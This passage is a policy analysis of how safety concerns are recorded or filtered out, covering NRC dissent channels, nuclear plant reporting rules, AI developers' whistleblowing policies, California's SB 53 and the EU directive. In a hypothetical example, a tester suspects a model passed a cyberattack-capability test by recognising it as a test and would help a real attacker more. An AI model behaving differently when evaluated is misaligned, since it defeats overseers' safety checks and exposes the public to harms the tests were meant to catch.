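Mara works for a licensee, so she cannot use the NRC's internal procedures. Her main formal channel is the plant's corrective action programme. Its legal basis is the NRC's quality assurance rules for reactors, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50. Licensees must promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", such as malfunctions and defective equipment. If a condition is significant, they must also find its cause and prevent a recurrence. They must document the condition, the cause and the remedy, and report all three to the appropriate managers.

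The screener's ranking of Mara's entry therefore affects how much the plant must record about it. If he ranks the slow valve as significant, the plant must document a cause. If he ranks it as routine, the rule still requires a prompt correction but does not specifically require a written explanation of the cause. He might also decide that the valve is not an adverse condition at all because it closes within its limit. This may determine what happens to Mara's concern, but the rule does not specify what he must record about the decision.

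Each plant sets the details of its programme, including who can open an entry, who ranks it and when an evaluation is due. The licensee also sets its own record-keeping requirements, within the limits of other NRC rules. NRC inspectors can examine the entries. The licensee does not have to follow the NRC's advice on feedback and appeals.

No general NRC regulation requires a licensee to run an employee concerns programme, though the agency encourages alternatives to the normal channel. The programme's staff could look into Mara's concern or ask someone else to. The plant's own procedure sets the deadline, the written record and any right of appeal.

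Confidentiality is one of the main attractions of these programmes, but it can make their records less useful. If Mara's worry about the valve is in a restricted file, the engineer reading the corrective action entries may never connect it with the stiff seals the storekeeper reported. Someone in line management will also have to test or repair the valve. The programme could deal with both problems by entering the technical fault in the main system without Mara's name and keeping a private note that links the entry to her.

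The NRC's 1996 policy statement on freedom to raise concerns applies to all of these channels, but it does not create any of them or prescribe a form, a deadline or a period for keeping records. Separate regulations, such as 10 CFR 50.7, forbid retaliation, so the NRC can penalise a licensee that punishes Mara for speaking up. If a licensee never answers her, the NRC cannot penalise it under the policy statement alone, although leaving a faulty valve in service might break other rules.

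### When an evaluation ends in "not reportable"

10 CFR Part 21 governs how licensees and suppliers of "basic components" evaluate possible defects and report them to the NRC. Basic components are broadly the parts and related services that a plant depends on for safety. A firm must evaluate whether a deviation or a failure to comply could create a substantial safety hazard. A deviation is a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase documents, and a failure to comply is a breach of the law or of an NRC requirement.

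The firm must complete the evaluation within 60 days of discovery or send the NRC an interim report explaining what it is doing and when it will finish. If it finds a reportable defect, it must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. Officers who knowingly and consciously fail to notify the agency can face civil penalties. A supplier that cannot do the evaluation must tell its customers within five working days of realising this, so that they can do it instead.

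Section 21.51 requires firms to keep evaluations of "all deviations and failures to comply" for at least five years after the evaluation date. This includes evaluations that end in "not reportable", because the rule defines an evaluation as the process of determining whether a hazard could exist, whatever the answer.

Part 21 contains one of the clearest requirements in the nuclear rules to keep a record of a concern that went no further, but it does not prescribe how much reasoning an evaluation must contain. The procedure that Babcock and Wilcox adopted after Three Mile Island specifically required reasons. The five-year retention period is also short for equipment that may stay in service for decades. The NRC can inspect the records, but the rule gives the employee who spotted the problem no right to read the evaluation or appeal against it.

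The duty also starts only at discovery, which Part 21 defines as the completion of the document that first identifies a deviation or failure to comply. A worry that nobody has written down therefore does not start the 60 days. Mara's valve might never trigger the duty, because it still meets its ten-second limit. If a supplier's engineer concluded over the telephone that there was no deviation, there would be no evaluation to preserve under section 21.51.

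These requirements may change, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations and guidance within 18 months. Firms will need to check the periods against the current text.

### What each channel records

The table shows what the rules require. Individual managers and plants may keep fuller records.

| Channel | Record that the concern arrived | Record of the reasons | Record of the informal first step |
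|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with an NRC supervisor | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| NRC open door policy | Not required by the rules on formal dissent | Not required by those rules | Not required by those rules |
| Asking to come off an NRC document's list | No trace on the official copy | Not required | Not required |
| Non-concurrence | Numbered form | Required if the employee asks for a written evaluation | Not required |
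| DPO, full process | Numbered case file | Required in the panel's report and the decision | Names and approximate dates, from the submitter |
| DPO withdrawn after rapid resolution | File kept, but not posted internally | Email describing the resolution | Names and approximate dates, from the submitter |
| Corrective action programme | Entry in the plant's system | Cause and remedy, for significant conditions | Not required |
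| Employee concerns programme | Depends on the plant | Depends on the plant | Depends on the plant |
| 10 CFR Part 21 | Document identifying the deviation or failure to comply | Evaluation kept for at least five years, even if "not reportable" | Not required |

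## Do the nuclear industry's formal channels work?

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) concludes that the agency had no accurate list of the formal dissents its staff had filed. When the inspector general asked about closed differing professional opinions, staff did "extensive research" and produced a list that stopped at 1998, omitted cases that had ended early and included one that was still open.

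The NRC or its inspector general reviewed the agency's dissent channels at least eight times between 1987 and 2018. The reviews show reasonably well how staff use the channels and how much they trust them, but contain almost no evidence on whether the channels make nuclear power safer.

### Few cases and incomplete files

At the time of the 2000 audit, an employee first filed a written "differing professional view" with their own office, and could then take it to the top of the agency as a "differing professional opinion" (DPO). Three of the seven offices the auditors examined kept a count of the views they received. One headquarters office could not account for any files from before 1998.

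A special panel of managers and a union representative then reviewed every case since 1994. NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002) reports 47 cases, of which 39 were differing professional views and 8 were differing professional opinions (DPOs). Nobody had tracked the views' progress in a single system until April 2001. The panel thought the two stages mostly duplicated each other and recommended a single stage under one programme manager, which is roughly how the DPO programme works now.

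Staff have used the newer version sparingly. According to the NRC's summary of its 2014 assessment, they had filed 28 DPOs since 2004, or two to three a year, at an agency that makes hundreds if not thousands of decisions each year.

Non-concurrence, which the NRC introduced across the agency in November 2006, had the same record-keeping problem. Auditors for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) searched the document system using the label that every form was supposed to carry, and found seven forms. Further searches brought the total to 20 forms filed over three years, and the auditors thought there might be more. The programme's managers had no complete record. They had 1.5 full-time posts to run both non-concurrence and DPOs, and $3,000 a year for the whole differing views programme.

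A low number of cases could mean that supervisors listen to staff, or that staff have given up. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) found wide agreement among the people interviewed at the NRC that the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, and that nobody can measure how many disagreements staff settle in the ordinary course of work. The NRC therefore has the least evidence about these everyday discussions, although staff use them more than any other channel.

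### What filing achieved

No review fully counts how often a dissent changed the outcome. The 2002 NRC panel named two cases out of 47 that had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions". Two is a minimum, because the panel was looking for people who deserved an award and had not received one. It set aside six others whom the NRC had already recognised, some of whom may also have changed decisions. The NRC's 2014 summary mentions 24 DPO decisions but doesn't give the number that favoured the filer. In 2018 Harrison recommended that the agency start tracking which cases had made a positive difference.

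The auditors in 2000 came across several ways for a dissent to fail without anyone finding it wrong:

- A supervisor refused to give an employee time to write up a concern, so he never filed it.
- An office director received a panel's recommendations and took seven months to tell the filer his decision.
- A panel rejected one employee's technical argument but found flaws in the programme he had criticised. The office director accepted its proposed improvements, and the division director who was supposed to make them ignored them.

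The NRC Office of the Inspector General interviewed 27 people who had filed concerns. Only nine thought the agency had directly addressed their issue, but 18 said they would use the process again.

In one case, the choice of reviewers appears to have mattered a good deal. The members of the first panel reported to a director who disagreed with the filer, and they rejected his view. When he pursued it as a DPO, a second panel whose members did not report to that director reversed the decision. The 2002 reviewers proposed abolishing the second panel as duplication, which would have removed the step that reversed this rejection. By then the NRC had told offices to choose panel chairs, and where possible members, who had no authority over the filer. That would not have helped here, because the problem was the director's authority over the panel.

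William Travers, then the NRC's executive director, objected to judging the programme by whether filers were satisfied. He argued that the process was "about disclosure, not about consensus", and should be judged on accuracy, completeness and timeliness. His objection was reasonable, since a filer can lose because they are wrong. But the programme was failing his tests too, because files were incomplete and deadlines were missed.

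Staff and managers also disagreed about what non-concurrence was for. Some of the managers who signed disputed documents told auditors in 2010 that the process succeeded once somebody raised a differing view. Some filers thought it succeeded only if management also considered that view.

### How long cases took

In 2000 an office was supposed to decide on a differing professional view within 49 days. Average times ranged from 45 to 198 days across the seven offices, and only one office met the deadlines. Just 5 of the 27 filers remembered being told about a delay, although 12 thought their cases had moved quickly enough.

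The NRC Office of the Inspector General calculated that DPOs took about 200 days on average, but it left out two cases. One had been open for six years, and the other took five years, including three between the panel's findings and the decision. Including both would have raised the average to more than 900 days, which implies that the 200-day average came from only about three DPOs.

Delay was still a common complaint in 2018, when Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two programmes from interviews, written comments and an earlier assessment. The NRC's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness but could not confirm or refute the others, such as those about biased reviewers, because the agency tracked nothing else relevant.

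### Fear for careers

Sixteen of the 27 filers interviewed in 2000 believed some form of retaliation follows a dissent. The auditors listed 30 instances of "perceived retaliation or chilling effect", but they defined this broadly. Six of the 30 concerned panels that had not dealt with every issue or managers who had not carried out recommendations, while four concerned appraisals or careers. Filers said colleagues close to retirement were more willing to risk filing. One man who was not afraid for himself had advised a newer employee not to file.

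In 2010 auditors checked the appraisals of people who had filed non-concurrences and found three whose ratings fell in the next appraisal period. Nothing in the appraisals linked the lower ratings to the dissents. This doesn't rule out retaliation, because a manager who lowered someone's rating for dissenting would be unlikely to record that reason.

Two surveys reported in 2014 gave opposite impressions. *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (Government Executive, 2014) reported that three quarters of the participants in one survey said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, 63 per cent felt excluded from work and 25 per cent thought they had missed a promotion. Only 32 per cent said that managers had fully considered their views. Nuke Power Talk (2014), a blog on nuclear policy, cautioned that the results came from a very small sample.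 In a statement reposted by Kearney (2014), the NRC accepted that some people who had used the non-concurrence process felt they had suffered for it.

The NRC's survey of DPO filers was much more favourable. All nine who replied said that management heard their views, eight said they were treated fairly, and seven thought the process added value to the final decision. But the agency approached only the 12 filers who still worked there, so it would have missed anyone like the former employee who told the auditors in 2000 that he would still be at the NRC if he had not filed a DPO. This survey probably underrepresented the most aggrieved users, whom the first survey may have overrepresented.

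Larger surveys cover all staff, including the great majority who have never filed anything. The NRC reported that 15 per cent of staff would be unwilling to use the DPO programme. It also reported that 18 per cent worried that using it could affect their careers and 46 per cent were unsure, so only about a third were confident that it would do them no harm.

*Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) compares the agency's 2012 survey, which 2,981 people answered, with one taken at Davis-Besse after the discovery of the hole in its reactor lid. Seventy per cent of workers at the plant felt free to raise concerns with management, and 69 per cent at the NRC were willing to use the formal dissent programmes. Filing a formal dissent takes more courage than speaking to a manager, so the comparison may understate how willing NRC staff were to raise concerns. Lochbaum's complaint about double standards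 is harder to dismiss, because the NRC had kept Davis-Besse shut until its owner made enough progress on safety culture, and nobody could impose a similar condition on the NRC.

In *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, alleged that the NRC had repeatedly investigated two employees who had objected over flood risks at one plant and earthquake risks at another. It said that the investigations had found no wrongdoing and that the employees' careers had suffered.

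The NRC then studied reprisal directly. A former manager of its dissent programmes wrote the study, which the agency released with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). According to its summary, the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive, but fear of it might keep employees from speaking. The agency blacked out the figures for people who had used the formal procedures, because the group was so small that readers might identify its members. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* shows that the agency had taken up seven of the study's nine proposals by early 2019. Most of the work was unfinished, including a plan for neutral fact-finders to look into claims of retaliation.

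### Millstone and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The NRC has had more power over the plants' channels for raising concerns than anyone has had over the NRC's own channels. At Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut owned by Northeast Utilities, the engineer George Galatis spent years challenging the way the company moved hot fuel into a storage pool, and in 1995 he petitioned the NRC. All three reactors were out of service by the spring of 1996. That October the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to pay for an independent firm to oversee it. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never did.

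Millstone's concerns programme therefore recovered under unusual conditions. Outsiders were watching it, and the company could not sell electricity from the plant until the NRC was satisfied. The owner also changed managers and repaired equipment during the shutdown, so nobody can say how much the new programme contributed.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the public utility where Carl Michelson worked, shows that a rebuilt programme can lose workers' trust. In 1985 TVA hired a contractor to interview workers at Watts Bar, a plant it was building in Tennessee. Employees raised thousands of concerns, and TVA set up a new concerns programme. In March 2016 the NRC wrote to TVA about a "chilled work environment" at the same plant, meaning some staff did not feel free to raise safety concerns. In 2017 TVA agreed to an NRC order requiring further improvements.

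The large number of concerns raised in 1985 shows that a lack of reports through a channel can be poor evidence of what employees know. That number doesn't establish how many of the concerns were right, or how many of the faults they described were dangerous.

### Nobody has measured the effect on safety

Accidents at nuclear plants are too rare to show whether one dissent programme works better than another. A more practical test would be to check who turned out to be right in old cases. The NRC keeps its old DPO files, so it could ask independent engineers to re-examine a sample of rejected dissents using evidence from later tests and failures. They would also need to review accepted dissents, since some may have led to pointless work.

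Harrison drew on a comparison of the NRC with NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration, which found that none of them had performance measures for their dissent programmes apart from surveys. The NRC's leaders agreed to keep the programmes even if no case ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal hearing. That is a reasonable policy for an employer, but it gives the agency little incentive to find out whether the hearings prevent harm.

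### The complaint that dissent takes too long

Lutz and Cole (2025) wrote *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants the United States to license and build new reactors more efficiently. In June 2025 the alliance held a workshop for former NRC officials, and it also interviewed others. Participants valued the DPO programme, and one said, "I shudder to think about what would happen if you didn't have a DPO." But they thought it took up too much time with minor issues and kept people from more important safety work.

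Between them, the participants had held five posts as commissioner and four as executive director, but only one as engineer. Their concern with cost is to be expected of former decision-makers. In 2018, Harrison had also found that people who decided dissents mostly worried about efficiency, while people who filed them mostly worried about whether the process was effective.

The complaint still deserves to be taken seriously. Ralph Architzel's DPO about debris in reactor sumps took almost fourteen months, including the appeal. A specialist who sits on a panel for half that time cannot review much else. Delay also harms the filer, because deferring a decision for three years is a way of filtering the concern, however thorough the eventual report. According to Lutz and Cole, some filers only want the agency to acknowledge and record their view, which ought to take days.

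Lutz and Cole recommended that managers narrow the scope of a DPO at the start, clarify what the filer wants and create "off-ramps", meaning ways to settle a dispute without escalating it. They also recommended matching the effort spent on each dissent to its importance for safety, and having filers confirm that the agency had summarised their concern correctly, though the NRC's 2023 rules already direct panels to ask for this confirmation. Harrison had made similar proposals, including a quick decision without a panel when an issue repeats an earlier one and the filer has nothing new to add.

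### Whether the exits would leave a record

If a concern can leave the process before anyone has opened a file on it, it can again be filtered out without a record. The proposals and existing procedures differ a good deal on whether they allow this.

| Way out of a dispute | When it is used | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a supervisor | Before filing | None required |
| Mediation when staff hear that a dissent is coming, proposed in 2018 | Before filing | None specified |
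| Rapid resolution, under the 2023 rules | After filing | The case file and an email describing the agreement |
| Quick decision without a panel, proposed in 2018 | After filing | The case file, with a right of appeal |

Bert Dunn's agreement with Nuclear Service at Babcock and Wilcox would have counted as a successful early settlement, but it did not make anyone responsible for checking that the plants received the new rule.

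Scaling the review to the importance of the issue carries another risk, because the two sides often disagree about importance, as they did in the Grand Gulf case. If a manager's rating determines how closely anyone examines a dissent, the manager can decide such a dispute in advance by rating the issue as unimportant. Narrowing carries a similar risk, because a manager in a hurry could answer a different claim from the one the filer made, as Architzel thought his panel had done.

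Lutz and Cole pointed to the NRC's Very Low Safety Significance Issue Resolution process as a model for part of the remedy. It lets inspectors stop pursuing a question about a plant's licence once they determine that it has very little bearing on safety. They must write down why they stopped, and they can return to the question if new information arises. An NRC office could treat dissents the same way, provided that it also gave the person who filed the dissent some control over the decision to stop pursuing it.

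Suppose Owen, the NRC engineer who wanted valve tests to cover freezing weather, agrees to settle his objection in a meeting. His manager could write: "Owen believes the tests miss a fault that appears in the cold. I am accepting them because the valve room is heated. We will look again if the heating fails or a valve of this type sticks in cold weather." Owen would confirm that the first sentence stated his concern accurately, even if he disagreed with the second. If he thought the manager had underrated the danger, he could refuse to settle and ask for the full review. The programme manager would keep the note where colleagues could find it, and someone outside Owen's office would check a sample of such notes each year.

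The note would need to be short and, in most cases, internal. The 2002 NRC panel feared that routinely publishing DPO files would discourage people from filing, and staff might avoid early conversations if each one produced a document. A note could therefore be required only when an employee says they still disagree and the manager wants to close or postpone the matter. If that happened fifty times a year and each note took fifteen minutes, the agency would spend about twelve and a half hours a year writing them. The rule would not help employees who never say they disagree, and it would depend on managers admitting that a disagreement remained.

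## What do AI developers' policies and the law require to happen to a concern?

OpenAI, like the NRC, expects staff to settle most safety disagreements by talking. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI tells employees that AI safety concerns are often best raised through "normal business channels", such as research discussions and launch meetings, because people need a lot of background to resolve them. The policy sets no deadline for these conversations and does not require anyone to record them. The latest version seems to be the one dated 12 January 2026.

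Suppose Ines tests models at an AI developer. A new model has passed a test of whether it would help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. But some of its answers suggest that it could distinguish the test from real use, and Ines suspects that it would give a real attacker more help. The company plans to release the model on Friday. Her concern resembles Mara's worry about the valve, because the test result is within the limit and nobody has broken a rule. How the company handles her concern depends a good deal on whether its policy covers doubts as well as breaches.

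### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI has separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm its customers, other people or society.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to raise it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, or the anonymous Integrity Line, among others | Normal business channels, or Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
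| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as a goal | No deadline |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with experts in the subject |
| The question they ask | Did someone break the law or a policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| How they find out | Documents and interviews | Not specified |
| Who settles the outcome | The investigator, with the appropriate manager | Compliance and the experts, or whoever they escalate it to |
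| What the employee hears | An update within 30 days in normal circumstances, and word when the case closes | Word that the review has ended, with no deadline |

If Ines goes to Compliance, the team can take her concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the release is a business or policy decision that the right people are already handling. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation".

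Compliance's question would have revealed that the summary Mara's plant manager read left out the cold weather. If the executive who approves Ines's model has heard only that it passed, Compliance could make sure the executive also receives Ines's evidence. A lighter process may also suit people who disagree with their colleagues but do not want to accuse them of anything.

But Compliance can answer its question without anyone finding out whether the model recognises the test. Once the executive has seen Ines's evidence and approved the release anyway, the review has served its purpose. The policy does not require the executive to explain the decision, or Compliance to record what the executive knew.

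Much also depends on how Compliance classifies a report when it arrives. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. It lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, as an example of an AI safety concern. If a team deliberately skips a test that the framework requires, an investigator might interview the team, but if the team skips it by mistake, the report could go to the review that has no deadlines. Ines would rarely know whether the team skipped the test on purpose, and Compliance would have to choose a procedure before anyone had gathered the facts.

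At OpenAI, Compliance tracks each concern that reaches it and communicates outcomes "to the extent appropriate", so there should be a record that an escalated concern was received. The policy does not specify whether that record includes the reasons for the outcome, how long OpenAI keeps it or who can read it later. Managers must escalate issues promptly, so a conversation with a manager can become a tracked concern, but only if the manager thinks there is something to escalate.

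OpenAI also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, OpenAI says, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This is sensible advice for a company where researchers disagree all the time, but Ines can follow it only if somebody has told her the reasoning.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

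The earlier policy, which OpenAI (2024) published in October, offered less to someone like Ines. It covered AI safety concerns mainly when they involved breaches of the law or company policy. Concerns about product launches, research plans or the company's general direction went to the teams responsible for those subjects, so her doubts about the test would probably have gone back to the people preparing the release. The company promised feedback only "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis".

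OpenAI therefore now reviews such concerns instead of returning them, though "a business or policy decision" is still one of the possible outcomes. It has also stopped asking employees not to carry out their own review or investigation. That request could have been awkward for testers, who would naturally pursue a doubt about a test by running another one. However, the new policy does not repeat the 2024 policy's ban on staff trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

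The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, compares the two versions in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy, and it judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so outsiders can't tell how many of the changes were a response to them.

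AIWI counts the two-day acknowledgement and the 30-day update among the main improvements, but both appear only in the procedure for misconduct. For an AI safety concern, the improvements are a named team that tracks it and a possible route to the board.

The gaps AIWI identified bear more directly on filtering. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right of appeal and no stated way to go straight to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not commit to publishing how often people use its channels, and it does not explain how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives. It also does not rule out claiming legal privilege over discussions of a report. A company can use that privilege to withhold communications with its lawyers from a court, so an employee might never be able to obtain a full record of why the company rejected a concern, even if one exists.

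AIWI nevertheless called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's, but only Anthropic had published anything similar, and AIWI considered Anthropic's policy partial.

### Breaches and doubts at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from its models. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 requires a process for staff to report possible breaches of the policy, by name or anonymously. Staff must have a choice of recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

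Anthropic commits to investigate each report promptly and to document the report and its findings. It also updates the board every quarter on all reports of possible breaches, including those it could not substantiate. This is a firmer commitment to record-keeping than OpenAI makes for AI safety concerns.

The Responsible Scaling Policy sets no deadline for an investigation and does not commit Anthropic to telling the employee what it found. It leaves the details to a separate noncompliance policy, which Anthropic first published in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), that version let people report anonymously through an outside service and sent the reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer. It also committed the company to monitoring and reviewing staff compliance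 with the policy, which AIWI regarded as a first among leading AI developers.

Anthropic posted a revised version in March 2026 that added more channels and a way for employees to inquire informally about possible violations. An inquiry might have suited Joseph Kelly at Babcock and Wilcox, who was not sure he had a safety concern. But the Responsible Scaling Policy's duty to document applies to reports and does not mention inquiries. If someone answers an inquiry with "that isn't a violation", the matter could end without a record.

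Ines would probably get that answer. Since its rewrite in February 2026, the policy has relied less on fixed requirements and more on the risk assessments Anthropic publishes. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" of whether an assessment is adequate. If they are satisfied with the cyberattack test, Ines is disputing their judgement, not reporting a breach of the policy. The officer also interprets the policy, so the same person can approve a risk assessment and decide whether that approval complied with the policy.

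Anthropic has another route for disputes about judgement. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which describes its models' dangers and its reasons for continuing to develop and release them. Before approving each report, it asks staff to point out weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive these comments along with the draft. After approving the report, they must share the comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors.

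Written criticism from Ines would therefore go to people above the decision-makers even if the decision-makers rejected it. This protects against filtering and resembles the NRC's practice of sending a non-concurrence form back to everyone who has to sign the draft. But nobody has to answer her comment or record why it changed nothing, and the board normally sees the comment only after the report is approved. However, if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

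Ines could also miss the chance to comment before Friday, because Risk Reports do not come out with each new model. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy describes the staff comment procedure only for Risk Reports.

If Anthropic starts using a powerful new model internally between two Risk Reports, the policy requires the next report to explain how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable in light of new information. Few of the nuclear procedures include anything like this. But the provision covers the company's own decisions, so the report could still omit a concern that somebody raised about one of them.

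Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, describes three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products, an anonymous channel for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Ines's concern fits best in the forum. The Hub's description of the forum does not say whether anyone must reply to a suggestion or whether its outcome is recorded.

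Anthropic may have broader internal rules. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic answered that its policy covered credible safety concerns even when no specific rule had been broken. It had not published that policy and said it expected to share more soon. The noncompliance policy followed a few weeks later, but it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

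### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public whistleblowing policy at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI in November 2025. Most of what outsiders know about the three companies' procedures comes from their general codes of conduct and their answers to the survey.

| Company | What it had published | What it told the Future of Life Institute |
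|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, which lists channels and forbids retaliation | Covers safety concerns that break no rule. Acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may go higher or to a regulator |
| Meta | A code of conduct that lists channels, describes investigations and forbids retaliation, and refers to a whistleblower policy the public cannot retrieve | No answers included |
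| xAI | A statement that staff may warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety | Explicitly covers violations of laws and regulations only. Compliance or Legal oversees the process. No deadlines |

On paper, Google DeepMind's deadlines for handling safety concerns are stronger than any OpenAI or Anthropic has published. If they work as described, Ines would get a decision within about three months, and could take her concern elsewhere if she didn't. At xAI, her concern might not be recognised, because no one has broken a law.

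These answers deserve some caution because the companies assessed themselves in a largely multiple-choice survey. Google DeepMind described its policy as public and pointed to Google's code of conduct, but the Future of Life Institute did not accept a general code as a whistleblowing policy. All four American developers that answered chose the most favourable description of their investigators' independence, which was that investigators could open an inquiry into senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Investigators with those powers may still not be free to decide the outcome. Under OpenAI's misconduct procedure, the investigator reports to the appropriate manager "for alignment on outcome".

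The companies also gave these answers before California's new law took effect in January 2026, and some may have changed their rules since. AIWI reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies by late that month. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, replied when asked whether they would. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* has since compared what seven AI developers have disclosed about their channels, and reports wide variation in scope, protection from retaliation and the independence of reviews.

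The survey's 16 questions covered matters such as anonymity, deadlines and retaliation, but not whether a company writes down its reasons when it closes a concern. Even a complete set of answers would therefore not show whether these companies keep decision records.

### California's monthly and quarterly reports

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. These developers are broadly those that train the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year.

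To use the anonymous internal reporting channel required by California's SB 53, an employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities present "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation (TFAIA SB 53)*, 2025). The company must then tell the employee every month how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. To update an anonymous employee, the company needs a system that can carry messages both ways.

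According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must also share summaries of the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except anyone accused in a report.

This quarterly duty may do more than the monthly one to prevent filtering. If a reviewer set Ines's report aside, the directors would still hear of it within little more than three months, even if everyone between her and them thought it unimportant. A summary can still lose the point, as Mara's did. "Employee questioned a cyber test; model passed; no action needed" would be accurate but would leave out the employee's reason for distrusting the pass.

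A company can more easily meet the monthly update requirement without deciding anything. The Act sets no deadline for ending an investigation, so the company could tell Ines every month that her report is still under review. It could also tell her that it has finished and will take no action, because the Act does not expressly require it to explain why. To send the updates and the summaries, the company would almost have to record what reports it received and what it did about them, but it could leave out its reasons.

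SB 53 gives access to the channel only to employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Ines would probably qualify because she tests models for dangerous abilities, but a sales engineer who saw the model behave in the same way with a customer might not. AIWI noticed that OpenAI doesn't restrict its anonymous line in this way and took this as a sign that the company may treat all its employees as covered.

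The Act also defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Ines does not know whether her model could contribute to such an incident, only that she doubts the test that was supposed to rule it out. The people who run the channel would have to decide whether her doubt amounts to "a specific and substantial danger". If they decided it did not, they could handle her concern under the company's ordinary policy, with no monthly updates and no summary to the directors.

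In its policy, OpenAI links to SB 53 and tells employees that they can use the California attorney general's hotline, but it does not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly summaries or a separate procedure for reports about senior leaders. AIWI noted that OpenAI may do these things in practice without listing them. SB 53 also requires developers to update the employee on an investigation, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI telling staff that its review of an AI safety concern is not a formal investigation. If a report qualified under SB 53, OpenAI would still owe the employee the updates, whatever it called the process.

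SB 53 is easier to enforce than the NRC's 1996 policy statement. Employees who successfully sue over a violation of its whistleblower provisions can recover their lawyers' fees, according to CalMatters. Developers must also give staff written notice of their rights each year, and Greenberg Traurig adds that employees must acknowledge it. The notice could matter more than it seems, because some hospital staff did not know what channels they had for raising concerns.

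### Reasons and deadlines in Europe

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive comes closer to requiring a decision record. Member states apply it through their own laws, which vary but must meet the directive's minimum standards. Organisations with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. The directive defines feedback as information about the action planned or taken and the grounds for it, so an employer that closes a report has to tell the employee why.

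Employers must also keep a record of every report they receive. If they write up a report made by telephone or in a meeting, they must let the person who made it check, correct and sign the text. A signed account would have made Ralph Architzel's dispute with the NRC over what he had claimed less likely.

| Law | Record that the report arrived | Record of the outcome | Record of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
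| SB 53 | Implied by the updates and summaries | Implied, because the company must report what it did | Not required |
| EU whistleblower directive | Required for every report | Implied, because the employee must receive feedback | Implied, because the feedback must give the grounds |

The directive protects people who report breaches, or reasonable suspicions of breaches, of EU law in particular fields. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act requires companies that supply the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from them. If Ines worked in Dublin, she might therefore argue that releasing a model based on an unreliable test breached this duty. Her employer would then have to give her an answer, with reasons, in about three months. If she made the same report in San Francisco,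 her employer would at most have to update her monthly, and would not have to give reasons.

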